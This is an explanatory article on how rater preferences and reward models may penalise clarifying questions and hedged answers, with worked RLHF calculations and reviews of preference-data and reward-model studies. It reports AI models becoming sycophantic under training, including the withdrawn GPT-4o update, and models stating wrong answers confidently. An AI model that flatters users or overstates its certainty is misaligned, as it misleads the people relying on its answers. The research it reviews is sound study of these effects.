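# Human raters' and reward models' bias against clarifying questions and hedged answers

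## How comparisons of answers become training rewards

Large language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further on judgments of which of two answers is better. People make some of these judgments, and models trained to imitate their judgments make the rest. This training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers judges prefer, so habits that judges dislike tend to become less common, even if they help users. Asking a question before answering and admitting uncertainty may be two such habits. Several studies find that judges mark both down, while others find the reverse.

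### Five replies to one request

Suppose a user writes, "My father is 84 and keeps falling. He refuses to leave his house. Should I move him into a care home anyway?" This prompt is value-laden, meaning that its answer depends on moral, political or religious commitments that people disagree about. A model could reply in at least five ways.

| Type of response | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
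| Direct answer | Commits to one reading of the request and one answer, without a question or a caveat | "Yes. Start arranging the move now, before he has a worse fall." |
| Clarifying question | Asks the user for missing information before answering | "Does his doctor think he can still make this decision himself?" |
| Hedged answer | Gives an answer and marks it as uncertain | "I'm not sure, but I think a move is probably right." |
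| Multi-view answer (an "Overton response" in some papers) | Sets out several readings or positions without choosing one | "Some families put safety first. Others hold that a man may take risks in his own home." |
| Declining | Gives no answer and takes no position | "I can't advise on this decision." |

The direct answer leaves out three uncertainties. The user may be using "should" to ask either what the law allows or what would be right. Some facts may be unknown, such as how dangerous the next fall would be or whether a daily carer would be enough. It may also be unclear whether the father's safety or his freedom to choose should prevail when the two conflict.

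A clarifying question works well for finding out what the user means, because the user knows. It can establish facts only to the extent that the user knows them, and nobody in the conversation knows when the father will next fall. It can also reveal what the son or daughter values, but the father may have different priorities, and knowing the child's view doesn't settle whose view should prevail. A hedge like "I'm not sure" leaves the user guessing whether the doubt is about the medical outlook or the ethics.

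Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, separated uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about facts. They gave six models 1,832 real Google search questions, a little under 60% of which had more than one reading. For example, the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is Merry Clayton on the record and Lisa Fischer on tour. The researchers compared accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on versions that spelled out the intended reading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 59.1% to 68.7%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went from 33.1% to 33.7%, because specifying which singer is meant helps little if the model can't supply her name. By default, the six models rarely asked a question or declined to answer. These trivia questions involve no conflict of values, so the experiment has no counterpart to the father's refusal.

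### From raters' choices to a score

A rater is a person who compares or scores model responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement, in which the rater reads a prompt with two responses and marks a preference on a scale. The scale may have five points, which allows a tie, or eight, which doesn't. Developers then commonly keep only which response won, so a faint preference counts the same as a strong one. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

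The resulting records are called preference data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) defines each record as a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. A dataset can therefore record a preference only where the two responses differ. If both replies to the care-home request are direct answers, the rater's choice doesn't show whether they would have preferred a clarifying question. The preferred response may also be poor, because the rater only has to judge it better than the other one. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outside researchers therefore work mostly with public datasets, which may differ from what the large companies use.

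Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers fit a reward model to the preference data. This is usually a language model with its output altered to give one number, a score, for any prompt and response. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

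Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. To fit the model, developers take each record, compute the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice, and adjust the model to raise it. If 55 of 100 raters choose the direct answer over the clarifying question, the best fit gives the direct answer a lead of ln(55/45), or about 0.20, because the formula converts that lead to 55%.

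Very different groups of raters can produce the same 0.20. A hundred raters might all be close to indifferent, each leaning slightly towards the direct answer, or 55 might firmly want a verdict while 45 firmly want the model to ask first. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, and note that much of this is probably noise. On a request like the care-home one, some of the disagreement could well be real.

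The kind of response that wins more comparisons can still have the lower average score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average gap in score between two kinds of response depends on the average log-odds of the choices between them. Log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. For example, a direct answer might be compared with ten clarifying questions, nine of them dull and one very apt. If the direct answer beats each dull question 60 to 40 but loses to the apt one 99 to 1, it wins 54% of all the comparisons, yet the questions have the higher average score.

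### How training enlarges a small preference

The reward model now stands in for the raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop for ChatGPT: the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Left unchecked, this can pull a model far from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. They maximise

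average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

where a policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible response, and β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the responses of the new policy.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives. Dividing the whole expression by β and gathering the logarithms turns it into a distance between the new policy and one particular target distribution, plus a constant. A distance of this kind is smallest when the two are equal, so the best policy is the target itself:

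new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

For any two responses the constant of proportionality cancels. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(difference in score / β).

Suppose a starting model has only two possible replies to the care-home request. It answers directly 80% of the time and asks a clarifying question 20% of the time, odds of 4 to 1. Raters prefer the direct answer by 55 to 45, a modest margin that is common in public datasets. This corresponds to a score difference of 0.20. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives 2.0, and exp(2.0) is about 7.4. Multiplying the original odds by 7.4 gives roughly 30 to 1, so the clarifying question falls from 20% of replies to about 3%, even though raters chose it in 45% of comparisons.

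Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which amounts to raising the raters' preference to a power between 10 and 100. The same calculation for other margins shows that the outcome is very sensitive to β.

| Raters' preference, direct answer to question | Asking after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 17% | 3% | about 1 in 2 billion |
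| 51 to 49 | 19% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 50 to 50 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 45 to 55 | 23% | 65% | almost 100% |

The last row matters because studies disagree about which way raters lean. If they lean slightly towards questions, the same process makes questions common. The result also depends on how often the model asked questions before training. A model that asks only 1% of the time would reach about 7% under a 55 to 45 preference for asking and β = 0.1, so questions that are rare before training can stay fairly rare even when raters prefer them.

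Training can eliminate the less popular response even when the reward model is accurate. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a reward model that reproduces a 51 to 49 preference perfectly. With no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the policy that earns the most reward always gives the majority's response. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of variety to the objective itself, which turns linear differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. A better training algorithm would only come closer to that result.

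Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one. In the two-reply example, the size of the gap then no longer matters. With four drafts, the user sees a question only if all four are questions, which happens 0.16% of the time.

The fall from 20% to 3% is an idealised illustration, not a forecast. Real models have countless possible replies, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and training stops short of the exact optimum, sometimes on purpose. Shapira and colleagues note similar limits in their own analysis. Their experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size, and they concern sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong. For factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the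 user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with, among other changes, an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became markedly more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The effect of rewarding directness likewise depends on the other reward signals used in training.

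If a slim majority of raters prefer firm verdicts on contested value questions, training could produce a model that gives one to nearly every family that asks. The model would then be deciding questions that those families might have good reason to decide for themselves.

### When a lower score is a bias

A needless question wastes the user's time. If someone asks which documents a care home requires for admission and the reply is "How does your father feel about moving?", a rater is right to mark it down. From here on, "bias" means a penalty larger than the response deserves. Showing that raters are biased against questions therefore requires an independent measure of what the question was worth, as well as a finding that raters choose direct answers more often.

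For factual requests, the value of a clarifying question or a hedge can be measured. A clarifying question is useful to the extent that knowing what the user meant improves the final answer. Baan and colleagues found that learning the intended reading improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's results by almost ten percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by about half a point, so a rater who penalised both equally for asking could be unfair to the first and about right on the second. A hedge can be checked against how often the hedged claims turn out to be wrong. "I'm not sure" is useful on claims that are wrong four times in ten, but a nuisance on claims that are almost never wrong.

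The care-home request has no reference answer to grade against. Part of it is factual, and a question about the father's mental capacity could be judged by whether it improves the advice. But the score a multi-view answer deserves depends on who should make the decision and how far a model should press its own view on that person. A low score will seem fair to people who think a good adviser takes a position and biased to those who think the choice belongs to the father, and this disagreement can't be settled with the preference data.

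## Raters' choices in public datasets: direct advice or a question first

Preference data can show how often raters chose a clarifying question, but not what score the question deserves. Movva and colleagues measured these choices in seven public datasets, without deciding in advance which features of a response to look for. The three most relevant datasets here are HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Reddit. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, contains raters' choices between responses from the company's early models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. In the Reddit dataset, people wrote the competing comments, and other users' upvotes determine which comment counts as preferred.

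The researchers first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness may decide the rater's choice on those prompts and their method is unlikely to detect it. They kept doubtful cases. The results therefore concern requests for advice, opinions, creative writing and the like, and don't show how raters treat a hedged answer to a trivia question.

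### From two responses to a win-rate change

For example, Response A to the care-home request might tell the user to start arranging the move, while Response B asks whether the doctor thinks the father can still make this decision himself.

An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting B's list from A's captures how the two differ, but people can't interpret the individual numbers. For each dataset, the researchers therefore train a separate sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few features. It has 32 features available and uses about four for a typical pair. If one feature tracks direct advice, its value is positive for this pair because A has more of it, and it would be negative if the two responses swapped places.

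To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with extreme values of that feature, along with their prompts, and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different samples. GPT-5-mini then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better, if either does. The researchers keep the description that correlates best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance. The correlations averaged 0.33 across the datasets, so the descriptions are approximate.

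The last step is a regression for each feature, fitted to the raters' choices:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·z + c·L)))

Here z is the value of the feature, L is the difference in word count between the responses, and a, b and c are the fitted numbers. The formula uses the Bradley–Terry curve, with a weighted sum in place of the difference in scores. Including L matters because raters in many datasets favour longer responses, and a reply that only asks a question is usually short.

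To make the result easier to read, the researchers leave out pairs where z is zero. In the rest, they replace z with 1 if A has more of the feature and with 0 if B has more. They then compute the win-rate change, which is how much A's predicted chance of winning changes when A rather than B has the feature, with length held constant. A change of 7 points means that A's chance rises from about 46.5% when B has the feature to about 53.5% when A has it, so the split is not 57 to 43.

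### Results for HH-RLHF, Reddit and Chatbot Arena

The table lists the features that bear most closely on questions and uncertainty, with descriptions lightly shortened.

| Dataset | What the response does | Win-rate change (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
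| HH-RLHF | Includes specifics: targeted clarifying questions, suggestions, resources | +6 | 5% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving substantive advice | +3 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification when the question is unclear | 0 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification or elaborating | +31 | 19% |
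| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Reddit | Doesn't ask the user follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers immediately without asking clarifying questions | −3 | 25% |
| Chatbot Arena | Asks clarifying questions or gives context or caveats first | −4 | 11% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |

In HH-RLHF, direct advice beat clarifying questions by about 53.5 to 46.5. Responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected lost by more, about 57 to 43. Movva and colleagues describe this as a consistent dislike of uncertainty and clarifying questions, but their other results are less consistent. A feature described in nearly the opposite way to the first, asking for clarification instead of giving advice, gained 3 points. This may be noise. Movva and colleagues count 15 of the 24 HH-RLHF features as statistically significant, and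 exactly 15 have effects of 4 points or more, which suggests that the 3-point gain is not significant.

The kind of question also seems to matter, and these raters evidently didn't object to questions in general. They slightly disfavored generic requests to "tell me more" and favored responses with targeted questions and concrete suggestions, though that feature doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of the suggestions. Responses that asked the user "why" gained 4 points, and those that closed with something like "Anything else?" gained 8.

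On Reddit, definitive answers gained 8 points, and concise, direct advice gained 31. The second feature combines brevity and directness with the absence of a question, so its gain can't be used to estimate the effect of asking a question. Comments that asked the original poster a follow-up question gained 9 points. A comment can give advice and then ask a question, which may explain why both direct advice and follow-up questions gained points.

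The Reddit effect sizes aren't comparable with those in HH-RLHF. The researchers kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing one, which removes close contests. In addition, most voters are onlookers. A clarifying question may be what the original poster needs, but it gives onlookers no advice to read until the poster replies.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena showed no clear preference about clarifying questions. Responses that answered immediately lost 3 points, and responses that first asked a question or gave context lost 4. Both effects are probably indistinguishable from zero, since only seven of the 22 Arena features are statistically significant and ten have larger effects than these two. Responses with noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers and hypotheticals, lost 21 points, and refusals lost 31.

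Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide a check on the Arena figures in *Feedback Forensics*, using a different method. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, across 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024, and compared the marks with visitors' votes. Their measure, "strength", works out as the share of all pairs in which the response with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost.

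Making more confident statements scored +0.10, acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, and ending with a follow-up question scored −0.03. These values look small next to the win-rate changes because the measure counts every pair, including those where neither response shows the trait more. The 21-point loss for noncommittal framing comes to about −0.05 when spread over all pairs in the same way, so the two analyses agree reasonably well on caution.

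Results on questions are harder to compare, because a question at the end of an answer is different from a question in place of one. Findeis and colleagues also didn't hold length constant or remove prompts with correct answers. More factually correct responses scored +0.11 in their data, so raters may have preferred confident responses partly because they were right more often, which would not be a mistake.

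### What a seven-point margin can hide

The autoencoder uses only the two responses, not the user's request, so it can give a necessary question and a needless one the same value, and the regression averages over both. Suppose that 70% of the clarifying questions in HH-RLHF were needless and lost to direct advice 60% of the time, while the remaining 30% were necessary and won 62% of the time. Direct advice would still win about 53% of comparisons overall, close to the actual figure, even though raters tended to prefer the necessary questions and reject the needless ones.

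Raters' choices seem to depend partly on the prompt. Movva and colleagues tested how well embeddings predict these choices, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HH-RLHF, embeddings of the responses alone reached 0.647. Adding terms for how each response relates to its prompt raised this to 0.674, a larger gain than the average across datasets. Only one HH-RLHF feature has a description specifying that the user's question was unclear, and its win-rate change is zero. In Tulu 3, another of the seven datasets, the win-rate change for asking for clarification when information is missing is +4 points. Both win-rate figures are weak evidence, since GPT-5 wrote the descriptions after reading only a few prompts and the feature values come only from the responses. But they are consistent with raters mostly penalising questions they find unnecessary.

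The features also combine behaviours that should be separate. "Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of giving a direct, specific answer" covers a model that says it doesn't know, one that changes the subject and perhaps one that gives a vague reply. Most of these are closer to declining than to hedging. A reply such as "I'm not sure, but I think a move is probably right" might have little in common with the responses that lost 14 points. HH-RLHF also includes dangerous requests, which its raters preferred the model to refuse. Responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. A single average for deflection can therefore hide opposite judgments on different prompts.

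The clarifying-question feature has a similar problem. The researchers repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with a second embedding model to check that their features didn't depend on the first. The closest match to "direct advice instead of clarifying questions" was a feature contrasting substantive answers with "expressing confusion or asking for clarification". Finding a similar feature with both embedding models suggests a real pattern in the data, but the pattern may include responses from models that had failed to understand.

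Such failures were more common in 2022, when Anthropic released HH-RLHF. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and Anthropic's models were far weaker than current ones. A weak model may ask a question because it missed something the user already said. A current model could read the care-home request and ask about the father's mental capacity, which bears directly on the decision. Raters who disliked the weak models' questions might welcome that one. But the direct advice in HH-RLHF came from the same weak models, and some of it was surely poor. We can't tell from the choices whether raters were too hard on the questions or too easy on the advice.

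Even a clean feature would show only a correlation, because nobody added or removed a question while keeping the rest of the response the same. The regression adjusts for length but not for other differences between the two responses, so a response with a question may lose because it was also dull or badly written. The researchers found a clear case of this in Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, where responses that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, apparently because they raised it on prompts where it was irrelevant.

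The features in the table also leave most of the choices in HH-RLHF unexplained. Together they reached an AUC of 0.587, while a reward model trained on the same data reached 0.789. The features therefore achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% on Chatbot Arena.

### An earlier analysis of the same dataset

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had already analysed HH-RLHF with features they chose themselves. They took 15,000 pairs from the dataset's helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. Each comparison was scored +1, 0 or −1. They then fitted a single regression on all 23 features.

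The joint regression addresses one weakness of the later study by holding the other 22 features constant when it estimates the effect of assertiveness. The estimate therefore excludes any effect of assertive responses also being more truthful, at least as GPT-4 judged truthfulness. GPT-4 could also consider the user's message, which it needed to judge features such as agreement with the user's beliefs. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

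No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so any effect of assertiveness, in either direction, was at most about 56 to 44. The 53.5 to 46.5 margin for direct advice is within that limit, but the 57 to 43 penalty for uncertainty and deflection slightly exceeds it. One possible reason is that an evasive reply is usually also less informative, and a joint regression can attribute part of the loss to the lack of information.

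Sharma and colleagues' main finding was that matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, though truthfulness also helped. This suggests another reason why raters reject some clarifying questions. A user who asks "Should I move him into a care home anyway?" may already lean towards yes, and a question about the father's capacity casts doubt on that plan. A rater who agreed with the user might reject the question for that reason, without objecting to clarifying questions in general. Neither study separates these motives.

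Choosing features in advance limits researchers to finding preferences they thought to list. The autoencoder produced the clarifying-question feature without researchers specifying it in advance, and related features appeared when they retrained it from a different random start. Researchers can use an autoencoder to suggest what to measure, then use predefined features to measure it with more controls.

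### What a reward model could learn from these choices

A reward model can learn from a correlation between a feature of the answers and raters' choices, even if the feature didn't influence those choices. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid any uncertainty, when the raters wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible. They add that this fits earlier evidence that training on the dataset makes models more overconfident.

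The margin for direct advice is small, but training can enlarge it, as the calculation in the previous section shows. If a model starts by asking a question in 20% of replies, and its reward model learns exactly the 53.5 to 46.5 margin, training with β = 0.1 would reduce that share to about 6%. This example is simplified, and the actual result would also depend on the mix of preference datasets, since developers often combine several.

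The researchers showed that changing a small part of the Chatbot Arena data can change what a reward model learns. Arena visitors often voted for a response that fulfilled a harmful request over one that refused. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe response in only 8.9% of cases on a standard safety test, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other parts of the test.

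Developers could also reverse records involving clarifying questions, but choosing which ones to reverse would be harder. In the Arena pairs, the researchers could confirm that the refusals were appropriate by reading the requests. With a clarifying question, someone would first have to judge whether the request needed one, and the raters' choices don't contain that information.

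## Hedged factual answers: raters' choices and reward models' scores

The claim that raters penalise hedges unfairly dates back to *Relying on the Unreliable*, by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024). They asked nine models that were public in 2023 a set of 284 multiple-choice questions, usually instructing the models to say how sure they were. The models used confident wording more often than uncertain wording, and 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The researchers then looked for the cause in preference data and in a reward model.

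### Uncertain wording in four preference datasets

Zhou and colleagues compiled 105 expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", and 76 of certainty, such as "I'm confident", from the nine models' responses. They then looked for such wording in four preference datasets: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise.

Uncertain wording appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). About 53% of the texts with uncertain wording were therefore rejected, as were 52% of those with confident wording.

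Zhou and colleagues also compared the types of wording directly. Raters slightly preferred plain text, choosing it 9% more often than either confident or uncertain text. They liked uncertain text slightly less than confident text, choosing it 8% less often.

These three margins don't fit on a single scale. If they are gaps in percentage points, plain text leads confident text by 9 points and confident text leads uncertain text by 8, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that plain text leads uncertain text by about 17. The observed lead is 9. The three comparisons use different prompts and responses, so differences other than wording probably affect the margins.

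The counts have other weaknesses. HH-RLHF is one of the four datasets, so the counts partly repeat the previous section's evidence. Judging by its name, one of the other three is synthetic, so some of its choices may not come from people. The list of uncertain expressions includes "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which often introduce a refusal to answer, so some of the penalty may be for refusing.

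The counts also don't adjust for whether the texts were correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how models hedge without being asked to, found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. At those error rates, a rater who ignored hedges, always picked a correct answer over a wrong one, and otherwise picked at random would choose the hedged answer in only about 38% of comparisons. The older datasets contain different models and tasks, and real raters miss many errors, but differences in correctness alone could easily produce a gap of a few points.

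### Scores for replies about capital cities

OpenAssistant, an open-source project, trained a public reward model on these four datasets. Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", using 30 common expressions and 183 question–answer pairs. The table compares the model's average scores with how often people relied on each kind of wording in a separate experiment.

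| Wording | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's...") | 4.03 | 86% |
| Confident ("I'm certain it's...") | 0.82 | 89% |
| Uncertain ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model's penalty for uncertain wording looks far larger than the raters'. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 5.9-point lead in reward score gives plain wording a 99.7% chance of being chosen over uncertain wording. The raters' margin of nine percentage points corresponds to a chance of about 54.5%.

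But the two figures aren't directly comparable. In the preference data, a hedge may be one phrase in a long summary or conversation, and the two texts being compared usually differ in many other ways that affect the choice. In the capitals test, the wording is nearly all that changes, and it makes up most of a short reply. The formula also describes raters' choices only for responses similar to those in the training data, and these one-line replies may be quite different.

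It is also unclear whether the replies contained an answer. Zhou and colleagues describe the scored response as an expression "like 'I think it's'", but they also refer to question–answer pairs. If the replies stopped before naming a city, the reward model was scoring unfinished sentences, and the results would be weak evidence of how it scores hedged answers.

The reward model scored confident wording 3.2 points below plain wording, and uncertain wording 5.9 points below it. More than half of the penalty for uncertain wording therefore isn't specific to uncertainty. The model seems to have penalised any opening remark about confidence, and remarks expressing doubt more heavily.

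### What hedges are worth to users

The reliance figures come from a game in which 25 people in the United States saw trivia questions with the start of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin. The replies stopped before the answer, and participants decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They usually chose to look it up after an uncertain opening. Checking is a sensible response to a hedge, so this doesn't mean that they disliked it.

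Three further experiments, with 25 new participants each, tested whether hedges helped. Participants now saw complete answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on Marvin would score zero overall.

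In the first experiment, Marvin hedged every wrong answer and no correct ones, and participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In the second, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. Participants' accuracy was 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording was reliable again. In the third, Marvin hedged five correct answers. Accuracy was 66% in the early rounds but recovered to 98%.

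Well-placed hedges were therefore very useful, and confident errors did more lasting harm than needless hedges. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. Real models also place their hedges much less accurately than Marvin did. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a user who checked only hedged answers would have missed about three-quarters of the errors.

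### An ideal ordering of four answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models on complete answers whose correctness they knew. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", followed by the same correct or wrong answer. For a reward model that has some ability on the task, they proposed this ideal ordering, where r is the score:

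r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" The capital is Port Vila, and Luganville is another city. The ideal ordering of the four replies is as follows, with scores invented for illustration.

| Reply | Example score |
|---|---|
| "The answer is Port Vila." | 4 |
| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Port Vila." | 3 |
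| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Luganville." | 1 |
| "The answer is Luganville." | −1 |

The direct correct answer ranks first because a hedge might lead the user to check something that was already right. Both correct answers rank above both wrong ones, whatever their tone. The hedged wrong answer ranks above the direct wrong one because the hedge at least warns the user.

With scores like these, hedging earns more on average only when the answer is uncertain. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving it directly earns an average of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.0, and hedging earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. At 90%, the direct answer earns 3.5 and the hedged one 2.8. The two averages are equal at two-thirds, because hedging lowers the score of a correct answer by 1 point and raises the score of a wrong one by 2.

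Swapping the last two scores gives the direct wrong answer 1 and the hedged wrong answer −1. Hedging then lowers the score whether the answer is right or wrong, so a model trained on these scores should never hedge, however unsure it is. Whether models learn to admit doubt therefore depends mostly on how the two wrong answers are ranked.

### How five reward models ranked the answers

Fein and colleagues used four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, GSM8K-MC contains school mathematics problems, PlausibleQA pairs correct answers with plausible wrong ones, and BigBench contains mixed reasoning tasks. The five reward models included Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the public leaderboard RewardBench2 at the time. They also included the OpenAssistant model from the capitals test, which Fein and colleagues call DeBERTa after its underlying language model.

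| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer (range over benchmarks) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Same loss after the repair described below (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

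Overall, all five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were direct, though ideally they would score hedged wrong answers higher. The one exception among the 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 63% of the time.

Hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy, or how often the reward model scored the correct answer above a wrong one, by 22.6 points on average. Even Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one in only 27% of comparisons on GSM8K-MC, 43% on BigBench and 46% on MMLU.

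DeBERTa lost little accuracy because it had little to lose: it was close to guessing on many of these questions even without hedges. Its results also suggest that the capitals scores greatly overstated the penalty for hedging a complete answer. Those scores implied a 99.7% preference for plain over uncertain wording, but when the two versions gave the same wrong answer, DeBERTa preferred the direct one only 61–73% of the time. The two studies used different questions and phrases, so this isn't an exact replication.

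Scoring direct answers higher might be justified when a reward model can identify the correct answer, so Fein and colleagues looked separately at questions on which the model had ranked the unhedged answers incorrectly. This made little difference on MMLU, where Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it hadn't.

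The results may not apply to milder hedges, because the main test used only one phrase. In Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, people relied on answers with "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" 8% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". Fein and colleagues' phrase combines "not entirely sure" with "I think", so it is probably closer to a strong hedge than a mild one.

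### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues also proposed a fix that doesn't require retraining. A reward model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called activations, before it produces a score. For several hundred questions per benchmark, they recorded the activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answer. They averaged each group, subtracted the direct average from the hedged one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that separates hedged answers from direct ones.

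The repair removes the part of the activations, h, that lies along this direction:

h_new = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove (α = 1 removes all of it). The reward model then computes its score from h_new.

For example, suppose the hedged reply about Port Vila has a component of 2 in this direction, the direct reply has none, and the scoring step multiplies the component by −1.5. The hedge then lowers the score by 3 points, and the repair restores them. When the scoring step is linear, as it usually is, the repair makes the average scores of the hedged and direct examples used to find p equal. Scores within individual pairs can still differ, so other features of an answer can still affect whether its hedged version scores higher.

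The results fit this description. The average accuracy lost to hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the direct version of the correct answer 65% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 34% when it hadn't. The model had already contained information about which answers it could recognise, but its general penalty for hedging had hidden that information.

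The repair doesn't guarantee the ideal ordering, which requires a hedged wrong answer to score at least as high as a direct wrong answer every time. After the repair, the hedged wrong answer beat the direct one in 44% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the reward model and benchmark.

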